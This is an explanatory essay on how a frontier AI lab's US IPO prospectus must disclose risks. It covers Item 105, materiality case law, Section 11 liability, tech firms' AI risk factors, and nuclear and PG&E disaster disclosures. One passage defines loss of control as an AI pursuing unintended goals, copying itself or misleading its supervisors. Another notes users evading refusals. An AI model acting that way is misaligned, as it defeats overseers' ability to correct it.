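# Disclosing catastrophic and mission risks in a frontier AI lab's IPO prospectus

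## What a US prospectus must say about risk, and who is liable if it misleads

A prospectus is the document through which a company offers its shares to the public. US federal law shapes its contents, and its risk factors section must describe what makes the shares speculative or risky. For most companies, this section covers matters such as competition, debt and lawsuits. A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has more unusual risks to describe. People might use its models to cause mass harm, or the models might act against their makers' intent in ways nobody can stop. The company may also have bound itself to a mission that allows it to forgo profit.

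These became practical drafting problems in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June. OpenAI confidentially submitted draft offering documents the same month, and Anthropic filed publicly in October and began trading on 19 November. The law they all had to follow has no section on AI. Its main statutes date from 1933 and 1934, and courts developed its central ideas in cases about merger talks, fuel-oil tanks and bowling alleys.

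### How shares reach the public

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must register any offer or sale of its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, unless an exemption applies. To do so, it files a registration statement, typically on Form S-1, most of which is the prospectus. The prospectus matters more for a newcomer than for a listed company. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that a new public company typically has no reporting history, so investors often cannot find the information they need anywhere else.

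SEC staff then review the filing. They may read all of it, only the financial statements, or only what concerns a single issue, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019). Where a passage appears to conflict with the rules or lacks explanation, they send comments, and the company answers by letter and often amends the text. A company may go through early rounds with a draft that the public cannot see. Once it has dealt with every comment, it asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective, and the sale can go ahead. The SEC publishes both sides' letters no sooner than 20 business days after the statement takes effect, so people who buy in the IPO decide without knowing which passages the staff questioned.

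SEC staff will hold up a registration statement if they have reason to believe that it is materially incomplete or inaccurate, but they do not judge whether the investment is good. Declaring the statement effective does not mean that they endorse the company or guarantee that the disclosure is accurate. SEC rules require the company to print a notice to this effect on the prospectus cover. The law firm Olshan's *The SEC Warns Prospective Investors to Beware* quotes the agency as saying that "the SEC never 'approves' an offering."

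This restraint goes back to the 1933 Act. Congress "did not seek to substitute the judgement of regulators for that of investors", SEC chair Paul Atkins said in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (July 2026). A company may therefore sell shares in a business that it describes as a danger to the public, as long as the description is accurate and complete. Whether the business should exist is a matter for other agencies and laws.

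### Item 105, clause by clause

Regulation S-K, an SEC rulebook, sets out most of the non-financial content of a prospectus. Item 105 covers risk factors. Its current version comes from an amendment that the SEC announced in August 2020 and that took effect on 9 November (*Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*, 2020).

Item 105 requires a company to discuss the *material* factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. Until 2020 the standard was the "most significant" factors, and official guidance had used that phrase or the similar "principal" factors since 1964. The SEC changed the wording because risk sections kept growing. It cited Anne Beatty and colleagues, who found that risk-factor sections in annual reports grew by more than 50% in word count between 2006 and 2014, while the other sections grew by about 10%. One commenter objected that the new word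 might create a presumption that every listed risk is material, which would lead some companies to list fewer. The SEC (2020) disagreed, calling materiality a broad concept. It also refused a request to require disclosure of cybersecurity risk by name. Item 105 names no specific hazard, so a lab's lawyers must decide whether to list an AI catastrophe as a risk.

The company must group its risks under relevant headings, give each a subcaption that adequately describes it, and explain concisely how it affects the company or the shares. Some commenters wanted the gravest risks listed first. Another warned that uncertain and evolving risks would be hard to rank, and that the order itself could create liability. The Commission left the order to the company, so a reader cannot infer from a risk's place in the list how seriously management takes it.

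The section must also be in plain English. The SEC's Rule 421(d) sets out six principles for this, according to the law firm Pillsbury, including short sentences, concrete everyday words, the active voice, and no legal jargon or highly technical business terms. These are hard to follow when a company has to explain how a language model could evade its developers.

If the risk section runs past 15 pages, the company must put a summary of the principal risks near the front, in bullets or numbered statements and no longer than two pages. The summary may leave out risks that appear in the full section. SEC staff estimated that about 40% of filers would exceed the threshold, and the Commission hoped that some companies would shorten their risk sections to avoid having to add a summary. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms* reports Atkins's complaint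 that many companies kept their long lists and added the summary on top.

To deter boilerplate, Item 105 discourages companies from including risks that could apply to any company, and requires any they do include to go last, under the caption "General Risk Factors". One commenter asked the Commission to make companies also explain how each generic risk matters to their investors and what management does about it. The Commission declined, reasoning that the existing duty to explain how a risk affects the company already covered most of this. So Item 105 requires a company to describe a risk and its effects, but imposes no separate duty to describe precautions. A lab that writes at length about its safeguards does so by choice, or because its other statements would mislead without them.

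The SEC may narrow its risk-disclosure rule. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies with less than five years of public reporting omit risk factors from their annual and quarterly reports, according to Mondaq's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026). Its wider review of Regulation S-K was still under way in late November, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

### What "material" means

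The Supreme Court set the modern definition of materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before a vote. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Put another way, there must be a substantial likelihood that disclosing the missing fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Court, warned that if the bar were too low, companies afraid of liability for minor omissions would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". Atkins quoted the line fifty years later in support of shorter filings.

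Events that may never happen are harder to classify. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a manufacturer, Basic Incorporated, that publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks and then merged. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The company argued that talks could not be material until the parties had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and applied the *TSC* test to people who trade shares. For contingent events, it adopted a test that a federal appeals court had used twenty years earlier, which balances the probability that the event will occur against its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole.

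For example, suppose a company worth $1 trillion faces a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would erase 60% of its value. The disaster would cost $600 billion, so the expected loss is $6 billion a year. By comparison, a lawsuit with an 80% chance of costing the company $50 million has an expected loss of $40 million.

| Event | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
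| Catastrophe | 1% | $600 billion | $6 billion |
| Lawsuit | 80% | $50 million | $40 million |
| Catastrophe, much rarer | 1 in 15,000 | $600 billion | $40 million |

The lawsuit is eighty times as likely as the catastrophe, but its expected cost is 1/150 as large. The catastrophe is material, though a lawyer might argue otherwise because its expected cost of $6 billion is only 0.6% of the company's value, less than many share prices move in a day. The risk recurs every year, and a share price reflects all the years ahead. Over ten years the probability of at least one such event is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Suppose that investors who are unaware of the danger value the company at 25 times the cash it will pay out next year, a yield of 4%. An expected loss of 0.6% a year raises the yield they need to 4.6%, which supports a price of about 21.7 times the payout. The company is then worth about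 13%, or $130 billion, less than they thought, a difference that a reasonable investor would almost certainly consider important.

This comparison depends on the 1% yearly chance, though. A chance of 1 in 15,000 would bring the catastrophe down to the level of the lawsuit (last row of the table). There is no record of past events that would show which figure is right, so a company could sincerely believe either.

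The law sets no numerical threshold for materiality. *Basic* calls for a balance but supplies no formula, so the multiplication above is only an aid to thought. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy argued that reports of users losing their sense of smell could not be material unless they were statistically significant, and the Court unanimously rejected that threshold. SEC staff have warned accountants since 1999 against treating errors below 5% as automatically immaterial. Item 105 does not require a company to estimate probabilities, so it can warn of a catastrophe without telling investors whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million.

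### Who pays if the prospectus is wrong

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue if any part of the registration statement, when it became effective, contained an untrue statement of a material fact. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, and in most cases investors need not show that they read the prospectus.

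Investors can also bring this claim against everyone who signed the registration statement, including the chief executive and the chief financial officer; every director; the underwriters, which are the investment banks that manage and sell the offering; and experts such as auditors, for the parts they certified. Everyone except the company can avoid liability by showing that they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that the text was true and complete. Lawyers call this the due-diligence defence. For the parts that an expert certified, defendants other than that expert need only show that they had no reasonable ground to doubt them.

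The classic reading of the due diligence defence comes from *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a case brought after a builder of bowling alleys sold bonds to the public and went bankrupt. The underwriters had put sensible questions to management, but they and their lawyers had not checked the answers against the company's contracts and minutes. The court held that this was not enough. It also rejected the defence of an outside director who had joined the board only weeks before the offering and had relied on what colleagues told him. If a court applied the same reasoning to an AI lab, bankers could not simply take the founders' word about a model's dangers and would need to look at internal test results and incident reports. It is much less clear how deeply a bank must investigate a technical question on which specialists disagree.

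Damages are based on how far the share price has fallen. Someone who paid $100 a share in the IPO and still holds the shares when the suit begins, at a value of $40, can claim up to $60 a share, minus any part of the fall that the defendants prove had another cause. For a company that raised $50 billion, a 60% fall could lead to claims of up to $30 billion. After a catastrophe, the defendants would argue that the event itself caused the fall, and the buyers would answer that the company had hidden the risk of that event.

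Section 11 claims have several limits. Buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). This is easy in the first months after an ordinary IPO, when early holders have usually agreed not to sell, typically for 180 days, but it becomes difficult once their unregistered shares enter the market. Courts also judge the statement as of the day it became effective, so a lab is not liable for omitting a danger it could not have known about then. Finally, no one may sue more than three years after the offering, so shareholders would have no Section 11 claim if a lab left out a grave risk and the disaster came in year four.

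### Silence in a prospectus and silence afterwards

Once its shares trade, a company faces a different provision, Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule covers any false or misleading statement in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, but it is much harder for private plaintiffs to use. They must show that the defendant intended to deceive or was at least reckless, that they relied on the statement (which courts often presume when the shares trade in an efficient market), and that the statement caused their loss.

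The two provisions differ most in how they treat a company's silence. *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored liquids, including a high-sulphur fuel oil, in large tanks. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a cap on sulphur in ships' fuel, to apply from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public filings. In February 2018 it disclosed that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil was shrinking, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat as a known trend.

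The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough. Rule 10b-5 forbids lies and half-truths, but not pure omissions, in which a company says nothing on a subject. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but makes a pure omission if he says nothing. The Court contrasted the rule with Section 11, which expressly imposes liability for omitting a material fact that the rules require. The SEC can still punish a company that breaks its disclosure rules, but shareholders cannot collect damages under Rule 10b-5 for the silence alone.

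Leaving out a catastrophic risk is more legally dangerous for a lab in its prospectus than in any other document. Item 105 requires the prospectus to include material risks, so Section 11 covers the omission of one. The same omission in a later annual report would generally give private plaintiffs no claim. They would have one if the company had written, for example, that its safeguards reliably stop dangerous requests when its own tests showed that they do not, because that is a half-truth.

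### Forecasts and the words that protect them

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company against private suits over a forward-looking statement if the company labels the statement as such and attaches meaningful cautionary language, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The protection applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an IPO, when investors have no past filings against which to check the company's forecasts. A lab that predicts its revenue or the arrival of some new capability in its first prospectus therefore lacks this protection, though a similar prediction in a later annual report can qualify.

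Issuers can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine. If a prediction comes with sufficient warnings, the document as a whole "bespeaks caution", and a court can find that no reasonable investor would have taken the prediction as a promise. The leading case involved the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City, which Donald Trump financed with $675 million of bonds. The prospectus expressed the belief that the casino would earn enough to repay them, but warned that it had no operating history and that nobody had run a casino of that size in the city. A federal appeals court threw out the bondholders' suit in 1993. It also required warnings to be substantive and tailored to the specific prediction, a condition that still governs drafting. A blanket statement that the investment is risky is not enough.

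The doctrine covers only statements about the future. It does not excuse a false account of present facts, and a warning that something *may* happen is no defence if it already has. For further protection, some lawyers advise companies to present risk factors as opinions, which are harder to attack as false. Gibson Dunn's *Considerations for Preparing Your 2025 Form 10-K* (2026) recommends this approach.

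Risk factors thus help protect the company from liability as well as inform investors. Lawyers advise their clients to list hazards exhaustively so that they can invoke "bespeaks caution" and the statutory shelter, as Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes; Atkins calls the result "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". Omitting a risk can cost billions under Section 11, while including an unnecessary one adds a paragraph and perhaps slightly reduces demand for the shares. A clumsy warning can also mislead, and according to a practice note from Lexis Practice Advisor, disclosing risk factors "is, in itself, risky". On balance, though, the law pushes companies to warn too much. A lab's warning that its technology could be catastrophic is therefore weak evidence on its own that its managers expect a catastrophe. Detail that only this company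 could have written is better evidence, because a warning included only for legal protection does not need it.

### Frontier AI developers and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI labs train general-purpose models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, images and computer code and can then write, program, analyse data or carry out long tasks with software tools. Training these models takes large sums of money and computing power, which is one reason the labs turn to public markets. Because the models are general, the labs cannot list in advance everything that customers will do with them.

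Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using a model to cause mass harm, for example by developing a biological weapon or mounting a large cyberattack, with the model doing what they want. A model that can explain to a student how a virus infects cells may also help someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, filter what goes in and out, and close the accounts of abusers, but determined users look for wordings that get past the refusals and filters. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gives up most of these controls, because others can run and alter their own copies.

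Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intent in ways they cannot stop or correct. This can happen without anyone wanting to cause harm. Engineers reward some outputs in training and discourage others, rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully inspect what the model has learned. A system might come to pursue a goal that resembles the intended one in tests but differs from it elsewhere. If it can also run software, copy itself or mislead its supervisors, an error they would otherwise have fixed could spread beyond their control. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is, far more than about whether criminals will misuse AI.

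Item 105 covers both dangers only to the extent that they threaten an investment in the company. An attack that kills thousands of people is a risk factor because of its consequences for the developer, such as damages, criminal investigations, a ban on the product or the loss of customers. If the developer could expect to escape those consequences, the magnitude weighed in the *Basic* balancing test would be small however many people died. After an act of misuse, the developer could at least blame the criminal, but after a loss of control it would struggle to blame anyone else, because its own system did the harm. It is uncertain how much blaming the criminal would help in court, and a prospectus may have to disclose that uncertainty.

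## AI risk factors in the annual reports of established technology companies

Listed companies were warning investors about AI years before any frontier lab drafted a prospectus. The warnings appear in Form 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with the SEC, whose risk factors section follows the same Item 105 as a prospectus. The most relevant companies here are Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Nvidia (which designs most of the chips that train AI models). A lab's lawyers could borrow these companies' wording, and a reader can compare a lab's prospectus with it to see how much the lab adds to what large technology companies routinely disclose.

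### What the four companies warn of

Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 includes an AI risk factor of about 400 words. Microsoft warns that its models and training methods may be flawed, datasets biased or inaccurate, and AI output offensive or illegal. It also lists newer hazards, such as companion systems on which users come to depend, and "agentic" systems, which act on their own and may need human oversight. Its most serious warning is that poor practices by Microsoft or others could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society". It does not describe an attack that kills many people or a system that its operators cannot stop. The consequences it spells out are lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation.

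Two other passages come close to the subject. Microsoft warns that customers or criminals may misuse its AI products and that its efforts to prevent this may fail. It also warns that governments may restrict advanced models for safety, cybersecurity or national security reasons. The second warning covers the danger of frontier models only as a legal risk to the company.

The AI risk factor in Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 is half as long, although Alphabet owns one of the leading AI labs. The company lists harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, defamation, breaches of privacy and intellectual property, cybersecurity and the protection of minors. It adds that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society" and concedes that it may not find every failure in advance. Alphabet describes itself as a developer of frontier models in a separate risk factor on competition,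 which covers the risk that rivals will build something better or cheaper.

Meta has published the weights of many of its models. In its *Form 10-K* (2025), which covers 2024, it warned that it may not have "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its AI. It listed things they might do, including cyberattacks and activities that threaten people's safety. None of the other three companies' reports comes closer to describing catastrophic misuse, though an investor could not tell whether Meta meant a harassment campaign or an epidemic. Nvidia mostly sells the hardware on which other companies' models run. Its report for the year to January 2025 focused on the controversy and liability that might follow if AI products had unintended effects.

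In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) systematically classified the AI warnings in 50 companies' reports for 2024, including those of these four, and found no stronger warnings. For harms to society, they used a taxonomy that MIT researchers had compiled from more than 60 earlier frameworks. It includes a category for dangerous capabilities, such as weapons development or self-replication, that raise a system's potential for mass harm. They found no company that disclosed a risk in this category.

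They also noticed that the largest technology firms tended to attribute social harms to outsiders, such as people who misuse a model or supply faulty data, and rarely to their own work. Microsoft's 2026 text is a partial exception because it lists the company's own development practices among the possible causes.

### How the wording has changed since 2018

Microsoft gave AI its own risk factor in August 2018. It warned that algorithms might be flawed and datasets biased, and that it could be harmed by offering AI products that were controversial for their impact on human rights, privacy or employment. Most of these warnings remain. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2025) still listed flawed algorithms and biased datasets as risks, alongside newer warnings about AI-generated content. In 2026 Microsoft changed "algorithms" to "models", and the risk factor now also covers autonomous agents and AI companions.

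Microsoft's shift from warning of possible problems to acknowledging actual ones matters more than these additions. In 2018 it warned that its reputation might suffer if it offered controversial AI. In 2026 the company writes that "We have experienced, and expect to continue to experience" cases in which its AI has unintended consequences or operates contrary to its own policies. It does not disclose how many cases there were, what happened or what they cost.

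Alphabet's wording has changed less. In February 2019 the company told investors that new products, including those using AI, could raise new ethical, technological and legal challenges or worsen existing ones, and so harm its brands. Its report for 2025 contains nearly the same sentence, but adds "regulatory" to the list and states the challenges as fact. Alphabet added its separate AI risk factor later.

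The companies have updated the language of their risk factors to match their products, from biased algorithms to chatbots and agents, but the scale of the harm they describe has hardly changed. In 2018 they were worried about their reputations, and reputational damage is still the harm they describe most fully.

### How many companies warn about AI

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also counted warnings across the whole market. They searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies, covering the reporting years 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning", "generative" and "chatbot". They found over 110,000 matches in about 50,700 distinct sentences. In a random sample of 385 matches, only two were unrelated to AI. The researchers did not measure how many AI passages the search missed, so the counts are probably a little low.

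In 2020, 4% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors. In 2024, 43% did, about seven times the share in 2022. The share that mentioned AI in their business descriptions rose more slowly over the same five years, from 12% to nearly 25%.

In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, which is about 60% of the companies that warned about AI. Only 7% did the reverse. Some of the companies that only warned about AI may face real dangers from other people's use of it, as a bank does from fraudsters who clone voices. But a short warning also takes little effort to include, and the average company's was 2.7 sentences long.

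To see what the warnings contained, two of the researchers independently labelled 444 sentences from the 50 companies. The companies were the ten largest US technology firms, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had first warned about AI in 2024 without mentioning it in their business section. An average filing had 11 sentences on legal risk, 8 on competition, 5 on harms to society and 2 on reputation, with some sentences counted under more than one heading. The two researchers agreed least often about competition, where their labels matched on 82% of sentences.

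In October 2025 the Conference Board, a business research group, reported that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. This later count covers only the largest companies, a different population from the one behind the 43% figure, but both show that AI risk warnings have become common. The presence of one in a filing now tells an investor very little about the company.

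### Whether investors learn anything from risk factors

Accounting researchers have studied this for two decades, and their findings grow more pessimistic as the risk sections age.

John Campbell and colleagues (2014) studied the first years after the SEC began requiring risk factors in annual reports, in late 2005. They counted words linked to different kinds of risk, such as financial, legal and tax risk, and compared the counts with each company's circumstances. Companies facing more risk wrote more, and they wrote most about the kinds of risk they faced. Investors seemed to use the information. When a company disclosed more risk than its circumstances predicted, its shares tended to become more volatile and its value to fall, while the gap between better- and worse-informed investors narrowed. Annual reports also contain much other news, though, so it is hard to be sure that investors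 were reacting to the risk section.

Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) measured how specific companies' risk sections were. Their software counted the names of people, places and organisations, dates, percentages and sums of money in each section, then divided the total by the section's length. Share prices reacted more strongly to filings with higher scores, and analysts were better able to assess the risks of the companies that wrote them.

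Annual reports meanwhile became longer, less specific, more repetitive and harder to read, according to a study of reports from 1996 to 2013 by Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017). Using a statistical model that sorted the text into 150 topics, they found that fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors accounted for virtually all the growth in length. New requirements from the SEC and the accounting standard-setter explained most of this growth, so fear of lawsuits cannot be the whole reason for it.

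Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang (2019) compared market reactions to risk disclosures before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, the prices of shares, options and bonds responded when a company disclosed unexpected risks. Afterwards the response faded, which they link to companies that had begun to list immaterial risks because they feared being sued. The SEC cited the paper's word counts when it rewrote Item 105.

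On its own, that result could mean that the text had become uninformative or that investors had stopped reading it. *Lazy Prices* (Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, 2020) gives a reason to suspect the second. It compared the wording of each company's filings from 1995 to 2014 with that of its earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording did worse over the following months, with lower profits and more bankruptcies, and the effect was strongest for changes to the risk factors. An investor who bought the companies whose risk factors had changed least, and bet against those whose risk factors had changed most, would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk predict. Share prices barely moved when the filings came out.

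The two groups of results can both be right. Most of a mature risk section is repetition, so investors sensibly ignore it and miss the few sentences that are new. A test of prices only in the days after a filing would then make the section look uninformative. The trading profits may well have shrunk since, because funds can now compare filings by machine. None of the five studies covers a year after 2014, so they are evidence about risk factors in general, not about warnings of AI.

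### Why the warnings grow alike

The legal incentive to over-warn also makes warnings hard to remove. Suppose a company has warned for five years that criminals might misuse its software, and a new lawyer cuts the passage because nothing has ever happened. If an attack follows, shareholders can compare the two reports and argue that the company knew of the danger and chose to stop mentioning it. Nobody would have complained if the warning had stayed. A section that gains three risk factors a year and loses one will grow from 40 to 60 in a decade, even if the business is no riskier. Meta's risk factors filled 35 pages of its annual report for 2024 and 37 of its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026).

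Copying competitors' risk factors is easy and feels safe. A lawyer who drafts a risk section will normally read those of competitors, since omitting a hazard that every rival lists would look careless in court. In its 2025 report, Alphabet warns that its AI may harm "human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns". Microsoft's 2026 report lists human rights, privacy and employment in the same order, as did its 2018 report and Nvidia's report for the year to January 2025. The headings of the Microsoft and Alphabet risk factors differ by only a few words. Three companies with such different businesses are unlikely to have reached the same list in the same order independently, though the similarity does not prove who copied whom.

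Courts prefer tailored warnings, but a precise statement can turn out to be false, and it can give competitors, attackers or plaintiffs information to use against the company. Lawyers often settle on a long list of hazards, each described in a few general words.

Regulators have tried to improve disclosure in cybersecurity, where the problem arose earlier. Companies wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still dispute whether the disclosures improved, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. In 2023 the SEC went further and required companies to describe how they manage the risk.

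### A test for boilerplate

Boilerplate is wording that would fit almost any company. The simplest way to detect it is to replace the company's name with a rival's and check whether the sentence is still true. This test works on most AI warnings, but it sometimes flags useful sentences. For example, Alphabet reports that it earned more than 70% of its 2025 revenue from online advertising. The sentence would also be true of Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue that way, but it is still very informative about Alphabet. A second test avoids this mistake by asking what fact would show the sentence to be false. If no fact could, the sentence contains no information about the company.

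| Statement | Could a rival print it truthfully? | What would show it to be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: its AI models may be flawed | Yes | Nothing | Boilerplate |
| Alphabet: some uses of AI may have broad effects on society | Yes | Nothing | Boilerplate |
| Microsoft: its AI has sometimes operated against its policies | Probably | Records showing no such case | Some information |
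| Alphabet: advertising brought in over 70% of 2025 revenue | Meta could | The accounts | Informative |
| Microsoft: from late November 2023, state-linked hackers got into its email accounts through an old test account | No | The investigation's findings | Informative |

The first and last rows come from the same annual report. Microsoft can be exact about a danger when it has an incident to describe and has already disclosed it elsewhere, as it had with the hack. Its AI risk factor contains no date, number, product or incident, and the only proper name in it is Microsoft's. The passage would score close to zero on the measure that Hope and colleagues devised.

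A sentence that fails the test may still be true and describe a large danger. The company may not know enough to be more exact, which is plausible for a hazard that has never occurred. A sentence can also pass because of a minor detail, such as the name of a committee.

For a frontier lab, the warning "our models could be misused" fails both questions. A statement that a named model gave usable help with a dangerous task in a given share of tests, and that the company released the model with particular safeguards, would pass them. *Lazy Prices* found it useful to compare a company's wording with its earlier wording, but a first prospectus has no previous year's filing to compare with. Investors can instead compare the versions a company files publicly before the sale, then check its first annual report for warnings that have changed or disappeared.

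## How nuclear operators, a wildfire-prone utility and an oil company warned investors of disaster

Microsoft could be exact about the break-in to its email accounts because it had already happened. Companies in older and more dangerous industries have had to describe accidents that had not happened, or had happened only to other companies. A reactor meltdown, a wildfire started by a power line or a blowout at an offshore well can kill people and leave the company responsible with more claims than it can pay. Nuclear operators, the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and the oil company BP all warned their shareholders about such disasters, and PG&E and BP later had them.

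### How nuclear operators put a figure on an accident

Constellation Energy, which owns the largest fleet of reactors in the United States, warns in its annual report for 2025 that a major incident could "include loss of life and property damage" and that the liability "could exceed our resources, including insurance coverage". It also warns that an accident at a competitor's reactor could cost it money, and that one abroad could bring tighter regulation and weaken public support for nuclear power.

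The company then discloses that it carries $500 million of liability insurance for each site, that an industry pool covers claims above that, and that the limit for a single incident is $16.3 billion. All three arrangements come from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. When Congress passed it, insurers had almost no accidents on which to base a price, and a government study that year estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The Act encouraged private investment by limiting what operators would owe, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. Congress has extended the Act several times, most recently to the end of 2065, as Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) reports.

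If claims exceed the insurance at the site of an accident, the pool charges the owners of all 95 covered reactors up to $158.0 million per reactor, regardless of fault. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum total at $15.0 billion, or $15.5 billion with the site's own insurance. A possible 5% surcharge would raise the maximum payment to $165.9 million per reactor and the total, including the site's insurance, to about $16.3 billion.

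Constellation's share would be about $3.5 billion, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the accounts in the same annual report. It would not have to pay more than $520 million of that in any calendar year, so payment would take about seven years. The pool does not cover damage to the plant itself. For that, Constellation carries $1.5 billion of property insurance per site, above the required minimum of $1.06 billion, and would bear any further loss itself.

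Constellation does not estimate the probability of an accident, but an investor can make a rough estimate. The three best-known meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, occurred over roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That is about one per 6,700 reactor-years, or a chance of about 1.4% a year across the 95 US reactors. Multiplying that chance by $3.5 billion gives an expected cost to Constellation of about $50 million a year. The true figure is probably lower, because Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which today's site insurance would cover, and no US power company uses Chernobyl's reactor design.

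The $16.3 billion is a legal limit, not an estimate of the damage an accident could do. Japan's government put compensation and off-site clean-up after Fukushima at more than $100 billion. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, the Act provides that Congress would "thoroughly review" a US accident that exceeded the limit and act to compensate the public. Constellation warns that Congress might raise the money from the nuclear industry, so its shareholders cannot treat the limit as certain.

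The company is far more specific about the cost of closing its plants. It values this obligation at $12.9 billion, using a model that assigns probabilities to different costs and closing dates, and discloses that a 10% rise in estimated costs would add $750 million. Accounting rules require such an estimate because the plants will have to close one day, but neither those rules nor Item 105 requires one for a meltdown.

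Oklo, a newer company, plans to build small reactors but has not yet built one and has no licence to operate one. Oklo (2026) explains the Price-Anderson Act without giving a dollar figure, and warns that the Act does not cover damage to Oklo's own sites and that some countries have no nuclear liability law. Oklo's position also differs from Constellation's because, according to the American Nuclear Society, the $500 million insurance requirement applies to reactors above 100 megawatts, and Oklo is mainly developing 15- and 75-megawatt designs.

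Oklo also concedes that it might not find hidden design or construction defects until late, because the industry has so little commercial experience with this type of reactor. An AI lab could say much the same about its models. But Oklo needs a government licence before it can run a commercial reactor, and no US agency licenses AI models in this way.

No major accident has tested the nuclear operators' warnings. Three Mile Island, the worst in the US, happened in 1979, long before the SEC required companies to include risk factors in annual reports.

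### PG&E before and after the fires

PG&E supplies electricity and gas to about 16 million people in northern and central California. Its annual report for 2016 called its operations "inherently hazardous" and listed fire among many hazards, including storms, earthquakes and equipment failure. A separate risk factor covered the Butte fire of 2015, which killed two people and started when a tree touched one of PG&E's power lines. PG&E had set aside $750 million for claims. It described the fire as something that had already happened, whereas other companies have lost in court after presenting past events as mere possibilities.

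California law made such fires unusually expensive for utilities. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, courts have made utilities pay for property burned in fires their equipment started, even when the utilities were not negligent, on the theory that a utility can spread the cost among its customers. But a state regulator decides whether a utility can charge customers for that cost. In November 2017 it refused to let another utility, San Diego Gas & Electric, recover $379 million for fires from ten years earlier, which left the cost with shareholders.

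Fires across northern California killed 44 people in October 2017, and within days PG&E told investors that it had about $800 million of liability insurance. It suspended its dividend in December. Its annual report for 2017 gave the fires their own risk factor, explained inverse condemnation and warned that its losses could exceed its insurance. State investigators later traced many of the fires to PG&E's equipment, though not the deadliest one.

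In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission line that was almost a century old. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E had about $1.4 billion of insurance for that fire season. In January 2019 it told investors that its liabilities from the 2017 and 2018 fires could exceed $30 billion, and it filed for bankruptcy on 29 January. Its shares, worth about $70 before the 2017 fires, had fallen below $10. In the annual report that followed, PG&E wrote that its equipment had probably started the Camp Fire, recorded a $10.5 billion charge for it, and expressed substantial doubt that it could stay in business. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and left bankruptcy under a plan that promised $25.5 billion to victims, insurers and local governments.

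Shareholders had sued in June 2018 and widened their case after the Camp Fire. PG&E had already mentioned fire risk, so they argued that it had falsely assured them it followed the rules on trimming trees and maintaining its lines. Buyers of its bonds added Section 11 claims, which also covered directors and underwriters. The bankruptcy stopped the case against the company, and in 2022 a judge suspended the rest. When a federal appeals court lifted that suspension in 2024, no court had yet decided whether PG&E had misled investors.

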